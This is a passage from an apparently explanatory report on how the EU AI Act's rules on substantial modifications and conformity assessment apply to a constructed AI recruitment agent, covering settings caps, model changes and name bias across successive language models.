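| Use for promotions, with staff data and video analysis | Starts a new file | Likely |
| A cap of 500 rejections an hour instead of 50 | Repeats the calculation | Probably, if the first assessment relied on the cap |

The last change alters only one number in a settings menu, but it would remove the protection. At 40 emails a minute, the agent would take twelve and a half minutes to reach a cap of 500. In the example, the recruiter halts it before then, but all 400 emails still go out if there is no delay. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, but changing a small setting can matter more than either.

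CERRE notes that a provider can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. This provider tests cut-offs from 40 to 70 and two language models before release, so that it can later switch between them without repeating the assessment (J). This makes the first assessment cost more and later ones rarer. However, listing "future models" as a planned change without testing any would be unconvincing. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the first of three successive OpenAI models favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points, the second favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61, and the third showed no clear gap. A plan could at most specify the tests that a new model has to pass, and no authority has yet confirmed that this would be enough.

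Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn during use, changes that the provider determined in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Nugteren objects that the definition of a substantial modification treats changes as separate events, whereas an agent with a memory may adapt a little with every task, and asks for guidance on when these small adaptations add up to a substantial modification. The question does not arise for the constructed agent because it keeps no memory from one application to the next (J).

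The chain could also make a substantial modification itself, for example by using the agent for promotions. It would then become the provider of the modified system and need its own risk file. It would also have to inform its employees and their representatives before using the agent on staff. To make an accidental modification less likely, the original provider locks the settings to the tested range and gives the agent no access to staff records.
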